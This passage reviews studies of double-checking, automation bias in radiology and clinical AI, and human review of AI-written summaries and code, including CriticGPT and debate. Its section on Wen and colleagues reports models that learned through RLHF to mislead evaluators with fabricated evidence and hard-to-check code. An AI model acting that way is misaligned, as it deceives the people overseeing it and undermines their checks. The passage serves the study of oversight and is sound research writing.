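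The advice is plausible, but the study didn't measure catch rates, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may have overlooked more defects in the long changes, or those changes may have had more routine lines with nothing wrong. Conley writes in a blog post about the study that the logged defect data weren't reliable enough to use, so the analysts counted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. They counted as a defect any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review, which could include matters of taste. Reviewers also spent very different amounts of time on the same code.

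### When a second look helps

Whether a second look helps depends on why the first one failed. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) showed 34 online volunteers each display twice, among hundreds of others, to see whether they would miss the same targets again. The volunteers missed 22% of targets that stood apart from other letters and 31% of those in crowded clusters. They could undo an accidental response within a second, so most of these misses were failures to see the target.

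The volunteers averaged 0.20 for isolated targets and 0.30 for crowded ones, on a scale where 0 means the two misses are independent and 1 means people repeat every miss. The scale is essentially the correlation *r* from the previous section, applied to one person's two attempts. At these values, a second look by the same person would find roughly half to three fifths of what the first look missed.

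This is encouraging for errors that anyone would recognise once they looked. Wolfe and colleagues describe related work in which people were more likely to miss faint targets both times. In code review, a reviewer who skips over a misspelled variable may well catch it on a second reading, but one who doesn't know that an older system accepts only 50 requests a second will approve code that exceeds that limit however often they read it.

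### Knowing that someone else is checking

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. Whether it happens in double checks seems to depend on what the second person can see.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, ran two experiments with simulated mammograms. Participants searched visual noise for the letter E and ignored similar-looking Fs. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E. Participants had to move a sharpening tool over any part of an image to see it clearly, so Cymek could record how much they inspected and for how long.

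In the first experiment, 60 people worked as solo, first or second inspectors, and nobody saw a partner's results. Knowing they had a partner did not measurably change people's effort. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%, but these differences could be due to chance. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, the pairs found 71%, close to the roughly 73% expected from independent checkers with the same catch rates. The pairs also raised almost twice as many false alarms as solo inspectors, though false alarms were rare.

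In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that were presented as their partner's but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for three quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, against 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. The second inspectors' time didn't differ significantly from that of solo inspectors, who spent 7.6 seconds. Second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, and solo inspectors found 3.2. Each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

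Cymek also summarises earlier work, much of it from Dietrich Manzey's research group in Berlin. The results vary with the task and the partner.

| Task | What people knew about their partner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two people monitoring an automated chemical plant at once | The partner was monitoring it too | Each cross-checked less; in one study, pairs together checked no more than one person alone |
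| Checking a document second | The first checker was highly reliable | Less time spent, more errors missed |
| Checking a document second | The first checker was less reliable | No such drop |
| Inspecting images of a copper part second | Some heard that the first inspector was an expert, but the first inspector found only 66% of flaws | Those told this found as many flaws as those who weren't |
| Checking chemicals while doing two other tasks | Second checkers saw a highly reliable partner's ratings | Second checkers made much less effort |
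| Checking chemicals while doing two other tasks | Neither checker saw the other's ratings | No drop |

People reduced their effort most when they could see that their partner was good and they had other things to do themselves. This seems a reasonable response to evidence rather than a failing of character. A busy code owner reading findings from a tool that is usually right is in roughly the same situation. Even so, pairs in the chemical-checking experiments found more defects than individuals did.

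Cymek describes aviation studies by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which two-person crews monitoring an autopilot detected no more failures than individuals did. The researchers suspected that each crew member had cross-checked less, but they didn't measure effort directly. The crew members also worked at the same time, so either could assume that the other was watching.

### Two nurses and one dose

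Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. A classic comparison cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, or about one fewer for every 1,200 medications, and the researchers who made the comparison questioned whether the difference mattered clinically. Double-checking may still be worthwhile for the most dangerous drugs.

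Other results are weaker. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that let one nurse check drugs that had previously needed two, and found no significant change in reported errors. But the hospital compared four errors in seven months with five in the same months a year earlier, too few to reveal much, and errors that nobody noticed or reported weren't counted. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that it lowers error rates overall. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* makes a stronger claim, citing a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking is not effective. That claim isn't justified if nurses in the reviewed studies often skipped the check, and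 most of those studies didn't define or measure adherence.

There is good reason to suspect that hospital staff often didn't carry out double checks in full. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which staff had to spot planted errors and give an opioid safely, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps of a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, and only 48% did it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. It also warns that a documented double check may have been anything from a separate calculation to one nurse confirming what the other had just said.

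### From volunteers to professionals

The effect of rare errors is the one best supported by evidence from professionals. It appeared in the radiologists, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in airport security officers too. The proposed explanations, slips of the hand and mind wandering, are less certain because they come from experiments in which volunteers made hundreds of quick decisions about simple pictures. A radiologist who misses a tumour may do so for other reasons.

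Most direct measurements of loafing also come from laboratory tasks. Cymek recruited from a university participant pool, and her participants worked with strangers for about an hour. Colleagues who have worked together for years know much more about whom they can rely on, which could make the effect larger or smaller. Some studies find that two radiologists reading each mammogram detect slightly more cancers than one, another finds no difference, and another finds that extra false alarms outweigh the gain. These studies didn't measure how hard each radiologist looked. In one, radiologists detected marginally more cancers, with slightly more false alarms, when the second reader couldn't see the first one's diagnosis than when the second reader could.

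A more basic difference from code review is that people looking for a T in the search experiments know exactly what it looks like, whereas a code reviewer often has to work out what the code should do before anything looks wrong. That reasoning may keep reviewers more alert than scanning letters does, but it also takes more effort, so a reviewer who expects to find nothing has more reason to skip it.

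## Experiments on people judging with AI advice

When the other checker is a machine, it usually assesses the same scan, funding proposal or patient history as the person and gives a verdict that the person can accept or reject. In the experiments below, the machine judged material it had not produced, so nobody relied on it to find flaws in its own work.

Someone who always agrees with software that is right nine times in ten will be right just as often, so researchers have to split the results by whether the advice was right.

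### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

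| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. A hospital that looked only at those cases would have concluded that its newest radiologists were as good as its most senior ones. The groups differed widely when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that this group averaged more than 15 years of practice.

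The radiologists scored 80% with correct advice and 20% with incorrect advice, so the gap combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. If a radiologist would have scored 50% unaided, each accounts for about half. Nobody measured unaided accuracy, but people often describe this result as a fall from 80% to 20%, which suggests that the radiologists would have scored 80% on their own.

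The error rate was also artificial. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. These conditions could have biased the result in either direction. Frequent errors gave the radiologists more chances to notice that the system was unreliable, so a tool that erred once in a hundred cases might mislead them more often on the cases it got wrong. But they might have been more careful if patients had been waiting for an answer.

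Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training in how to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for half of the physicians.

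Physicians whose AI recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations had none scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 20. This gap is averaged over six cases, but both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

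The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no untrained group. As Sánchez notes, the course didn't prevent the effect, but it may have reduced it.

### The same cases with and without AI

Two other experiments measured how well people did before they saw the AI's answer, so they can show when the advice helped and when it harmed. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones online. Each participant decided whether anything was wrong in each of three X-ray examinations, mostly of arms and hands. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The AI's verdict was correct for only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

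In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set deliberately included 14 cancers the software missed and 14 healthy cases it wrongly flagged.

| Who | Cases | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
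| Student radiographers | AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Student radiographers | AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Qualified radiographers | AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |
| Mammogram readers | Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Mammogram readers | Healthy cases the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

Wrong AI verdicts lowered the radiographers' overall accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and correct ones raised it by 13.4. Only the gain was statistically significant, so the loss could be due to chance. The radiographers did better unaided on the cases the AI got wrong than on those it got right, which suggests that the AI and the people found different cases hard. The theory predicts that such a pair can outperform either member, and here people's overall accuracy rose from about 52% to 61% with the AI's advice, slightly above the AI's own 57%. However,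 43% of participants did the study on a phone, where a hairline fracture may be hard to see, so their unaided scores are probably lower than they would be at work.

The loss was much smaller than the fall Dratsch and colleagues found, partly because it was measured against unaided judgement instead of against correct advice. The radiographers had also committed to an answer first, and they could see that the AI was unreliable. Their trust in it fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study.

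The drop in performance was far larger for the mammogram readers, who overlooked 29% of the 14 cancers when reading alone and 61% when the AI had left them unmarked. They made the same omission error as participants in the prescribing experiment described earlier, but with no false alarm elsewhere to distract them. The experiment measured the readers' performance on the items the machine missed, which is the decisive quantity in Strigini and colleagues' formula.

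False flags seemed to do no harm, and the readers cleared more of the healthy cases with AI than without. The software attached a suspicion score to each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which the marks had scores of 10% and 35%. Six of ten readers had wrongly picked out something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did after seeing those scores.

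Both results could also have occurred because the readers became less willing to call anything suspicious in the second session, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The design can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first. Eye tracking showed that readers looked around a little less on the missed cancers (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47), but a 6% difference hardly seems enough to explain a loss of 32 points. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI support and that the study tested only one company's software.

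### How AI support can still find more cancers

The best evidence in favour of AI advice comes from the same field. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The software rated the risk of each examination and marked suspicious areas. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read most examinations and two read the riskiest.

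Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and did 44% less reading. In an interim analysis, the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial's final results cover interval cancers, which appear between screenings and are the closest equivalent in screening to an error that gets past review. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI support was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

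These results come from a real screening programme, where errors had consequences and cancers were rare, so they deserve more weight than a test of ten readers when deciding whether AI-supported screening works. But the trial didn't report how many of the cancers missed by the software were found by radiologists. They may have found few of them, and the programme could still have improved screening overall.

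Suppose AI support lowers readers' detection of the cancers the software misses by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib and colleagues' study. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in their test set, so readers would have to find an extra 17% of the other 26 to make up for that loss. If it missed only one cancer in ten, an extra 4% of the rest would be enough. The harm done when reviewers relax because the software flags nothing can therefore be serious or small, depending mostly on how often the software misses something it should have flagged.

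In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Wendie Berg cautions that MASAI compared AI support with two human readers, whereas a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States. The trial had no data on deaths from breast cancer or on how many of the additional cancers would never have caused trouble.

AI has helped in colonoscopy too. Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible growths on the live video. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. A doctor can easily check a mark by looking at that spot again, but has no particular place to look when the software misses a growth.

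Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of these, 87 directly compared people with and without AI, and researchers reported an improvement with AI in 76. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of how well AI works, because the studies measured very different things, often in controlled settings, and few followed patients. An overall improvement also doesn't show what happened in the cases where the AI was wrong.

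### Ignoring good advice

People can also do worse by trusting a machine too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

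A physician who copied GPT-4's answers would have done better than most of those who thought the cases through. This doesn't make copying a good policy, because the physician would also have copied every mistake, and the researchers' prompts may have been better than the physicians' own. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation. A later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks found a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

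The broadest comparison is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as reviewing does.

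They also found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell which of the AI's answers to reject, while weaker people sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. AI models have improved greatly since those experiments, so more reviewers are now worse at the task than the AI they review. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong and colleagues, cites a newer analysis of 52 clinical studies, which similarly concluded that AI can help clinicians but that the two together seldom do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

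An organisation should compare people working with AI against whatever it would otherwise use. For a hospital that would otherwise have radiologists read scans alone, an improvement over people alone is a good result. A company that adds a human approver to a system that already works by itself needs to know whether the approver makes it better, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results give it reason to check.

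### Who catches a wrong verdict

Reviewers need to know roughly how accurate a model is, and they may not learn this from ordinary use. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers later tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, as Sánchez recounts. Each doctor had seen alerts for one patient at a time, which made it hard to tell how often the model missed cases.

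Skill in the task offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a weak spot in an artery), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap among 21 clinicians judging children's records. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time. The software was wrong in at most ten decisions, so the exact percentages mean very little. Clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong.

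The effect in these results has the same direction as in Dratsch and colleagues' study but a different size. Very experienced radiologists resisted all of the false aneurysms but only about half of the wrong mammogram grades. A BI-RADS grade is more open to doubt than whether a bulge is an aneurysm, and people may defer more when they are unsure of their own answer.

A reviewer may benefit more from information the machine lacks than from rechecking the information it used. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where screeners decide which reports to investigate. A risk-scoring tool advised them, and for a time a technical fault made some of its scores wrong. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's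 approval.

The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool didn't use. They therefore had reason to doubt a low score when the call was alarming. The mammogram readers lacked this kind of extra information because they looked at the same images as the software. Code owners are in the screeners' position if they know what the customer asked for, but closer to the mammogram readers' if they see only the changed lines and the AI's findings.

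This evidence from real decisions is encouraging but limited. Faulty inputs can produce a score that is plainly out of line with the case, which is easier to notice than a subtle misjudgement. The screeners did more than rubber-stamp the scores, because they could tell some of the wrong ones from the right ones, but they still followed some wrong scores. The study doesn't show how often reviewers would catch other kinds of error.

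Judging a case before seeing the AI's verdict does not always protect reviewers from its errors. The radiographers judged first and lost little to wrong advice, but judging first made hardly any difference in a study led by Filippo Pesapane, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. The radiologists followed the wrong grade in 36.1% of those cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct grade for it in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading.

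The second figure is more troubling because the radiologists who changed their answer had already got it right, while some of those who agreed with a wrong grade shown at the start might have chosen it anyway. An initial judgement at least leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI influenced them. Trials have tested judging first as a deliberate remedy under more conditions.

People defer to human advisers as well as to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Some reviewers are more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from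 AI instead of a person. However, the AI raised more false alarms, so the second readers had more errors to correct, and final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%.

### When the machine gives reasons

A popular proposal is to show reviewers the machine's reasons for its verdict so they can spot faulty reasoning. Its success seems to depend on whether they can check those reasons against something.

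*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment run with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social ventures. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Some worked without AI. Others saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, either alone or with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation. AI advice improved the screening, as measured against in-depth expert assessments, but adding rationales did not improve it further.

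The evaluators were working quickly, and it is easier to accept a fluent paragraph than to investigate it. Nobody could look up the right answer, because it takes years to learn whether an early-stage idea was good, and the experts may have been wrong about some of the ideas. The result therefore applies best to fast screening on matters of judgement, where reviewers can verify little of an explanation.

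Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a more favourable result with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from images and a short description, either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. The gains from seeing only a diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses were smaller and could be due to chance.

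When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who had seen its diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who had seen only the diagnosis. Radiologists who had seen a list of five possible diagnoses gave GPT-4's first choice at least 63% of the time when that choice was wrong. This is surprising, since a list of alternatives should encourage people to consider them. Perhaps the list looked so thorough that the radiologists felt they didn't need to do more work.

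Both comparisons are weakened by the fact that the radiologists in each group received different advice and faced different errors. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% when it ranked five possible diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. Some of the explanations' benefit may therefore have come from GPT-4's more accurate answers rather than from better checking by the radiologists.

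Heatmaps have produced similarly mixed results. In Pesapane's study, adding them cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong grades from 36.1% to 17.8%. But the sessions with heatmaps came last, so familiarity with the images could have contributed, although the sessions were at least a month apart. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, a heatmap without a verdict made people worse at recognising abnormal X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a trial in which clinicians scored 61.7% with a systematically biased AI and 63.9% when it came with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

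A heatmap can show that an AI relied on the wrong part of an image, but not that it misinterpreted the right part, and it marks nothing where the software missed a cancer. The 53 studies of explanations and confidence displays in Strong and colleagues' review also had mixed results. Researchers reported benefits in 38 of them and found in 22 that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or leading people to rely on the AI too much.

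### Losing the skill to disagree

If reviewers need skill to reject a wrong verdict, it matters whether working with AI reduces that skill. Sánchez describes in detail the most direct evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopy, but doctors still performed some procedures without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done in the three months after.

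The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. All were experienced, so they had already learned to search properly. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

No one randomly assigned patients or doctors to the two periods, so other changes could account for some or all of the fall. Patients seen later may have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors may also have used AI on the patients they were most worried about, leaving easier or healthier cases for the procedures without it. And three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may still have known how to search but fallen out of the habit of searching as hard, in which case they might recover quickly.

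Even if the fall is as large as reported, patients examined with AI could be better off than before, given how much the software raised detection in the colonoscopy trials. The harm would come when the software was unavailable, or when it failed to mark a growth and the doctor had to find it unaided. The second situation arises every day, and trials that report only overall detection can't show how often the doctor misses the growth too.

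Trainees may face a different problem, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A student who always sees the AI's diagnosis first may never learn to make one. No long-term study has compared doctors trained with and without AI, so this remains a prediction, but it is worrying given how readily inexperienced readers followed wrong advice. A hospital could start to test this by having its doctors read some cases without AI every month and tracking how many abnormalities they miss.

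## Experiments on people checking AI-written work with AI help

Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had people check summaries, code and factual claims with help from the model that wrote them or a closely related one. These experiments come closer to testing same-model review than the medical experiments, none of which tested it.

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used models far weaker than current ones, so their catch rates are a poor guide to what AI reviewers can find today. How people used the AI help may have changed less.

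### A model that criticised its own summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one OpenAI model both to write summaries and to criticise them. Each summary answered a question about a text, such as where a story takes place. Paid workers then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them. Everyone could consult the original text but was instructed to read only as much as they needed.

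For summaries written by the model, people working alone reported a flaw in 54% of cases, and people with critiques reported one in 78%. These figures don't measure the share of flawed summaries that people caught, because nobody knew how many of the summaries had flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor.

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, the researchers had people write summaries that each hid a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found 27% of these flaws on their own and 45% with AI critiques. The people who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones. But reviewers with help made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary.

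The critiques clearly helped, although reviewers still missed more than half of the seeded errors. The 45% figure is for flaws that people wrote, and the model might be more likely to overlook its own.

The model also seems to have detected flaws that its critiques left out. Besides writing critiques, it could estimate the probability that a summary was flawed. Saunders and colleagues had it write two summaries for the same question, then chose between them using either its probability estimates or people's judgements of how serious the problems in its critiques were. Choosing by probability gave better summaries, and this advantage didn't shrink in larger models.

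The probabilities may have reflected something vaguer than a specific flaw, such as a writing style often found in poor summaries. On two simpler tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the probabilities. Still, the summary result is a reason to ask a model how likely the work is to be wrong as well as what is wrong with it, because the estimate may indicate a possible error even when the model lists no problems.

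### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI had built both from the same partly trained model. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

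In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that any other folder whose name began the same way would also pass. A reviewer could confirm this within a minute by trying "/safedir2". In the same review, CriticGPT exaggerated the seriousness of several other issues.

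The researchers tested reviewers on bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code and on bugs that ChatGPT had made. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people working alone. On ChatGPT's own bugs, people who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working without them, and raters preferred the assisted reviews about 60% of the time.

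These reviews were no more complete than those CriticGPT wrote by itself. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, but still more than the reviews people wrote unaided. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so they did more to filter out its false alarms than to find what it had missed. This is useful if false alarms are the main problem, but by Strigini and colleagues' formula, the errors that escape depend on how many of the machine's misses the person catches.

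Neither set of bugs could show how often ChatGPT makes an error that both people and CriticGPT miss. People had written the inserted bugs, and ChatGPT's own bugs were in the test only because people had already found them. However, contractors had tried to insert bugs that CriticGPT would sometimes miss, which made the inserted bugs harder for it to catch.

Another experiment looked for overlooked errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this gap arose because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with.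 Still, the experiment shows that a related model can lead people to problems that an earlier reviewer missed.

An early critic model related to CriticGPT, about the size of GPT-4, was less useful on hard problems. In a separate test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming competition problem was correct, without running either. The critic's help made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that were hard to recognise, but the critic had only one attempt at each. Reviewers most need help with bugs this hard to see, though the critic might have been more useful with more attempts.

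### When training rewards approval

Developers often train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. If raters overlook certain errors, the training can reward outputs that contain them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge work that two small models produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. For questions about a long passage, 35 evaluators had three minutes to read the model's answer and its argument, with the passage available. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

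| Task | What the training rewarded | Accepted before training | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted ratings of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. After training, the question-answering model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model produced code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

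Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, so the result could be seen as built into the experiment. They chose that reward because evaluators in a pilot study relied on simple tests, and it agreed with people's verdicts almost as closely as people agreed with each other. This concern does not apply to the question-answering results, because one of those rewards came from ordinary users' preferences. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

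Evaluators on the question-answering task read the model's argument for its own answer, though none of the evaluators had a separate AI helper. A code owner who reads an agent's summary of its pull request gets similar help. If training has made such summaries more persuasive without improving the code, they will make the owner's checking worse. The experiment used models with only seven billion parameters, and developers now have better ways to reward correct code, so the effect could be much larger or smaller today.

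### One adviser or two

In a setup researchers call consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. Consultancy resembles same-model review because the person hears only the case for the work. If the answer is wrong, the person has to think of the objections without help.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an alternative. Two models argue for opposite answers, and each is more likely to win if it exposes a mistake in the other's case. The person only has to judge the objections, which may be easier than thinking of them. But if both debaters are copies of one model, an error that the model can't recognise may not come up.

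According to a summary of earlier studies in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), debate helped people when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as the text of a story the judge hadn't read. It gave little benefit when both had the same information, and extra rounds of argument didn't improve it. This suggests that debate would help code reviewers only a little, since they can usually open every file, though it might help more when a reviewer has ten minutes for two thousand lines and won't have read most of them.

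Jain and colleagues also tested a one-round debate as part of a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate. They had help from another version of Gemini, trained to search the web and check facts. Trained raters had separately determined which sentences were accurate.

The helper checked each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They focused on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, where its verdict was right 60.5% of the time. In the debate version, people saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

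People who saw the debate judged 64.9% of these sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% for people without help and 69.8% for people who saw one adviser's evidence, reasoning and verdict. Neither form of help made a significant difference overall. The debate didn't mislead people when the model was wrong, but it didn't help them when the model was right, so they may have ignored it. The debate was also very short, and neither side answered the other.

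### Verdicts and evidence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different groups different parts of the helper's output. Everyone with help could also search the web themselves.

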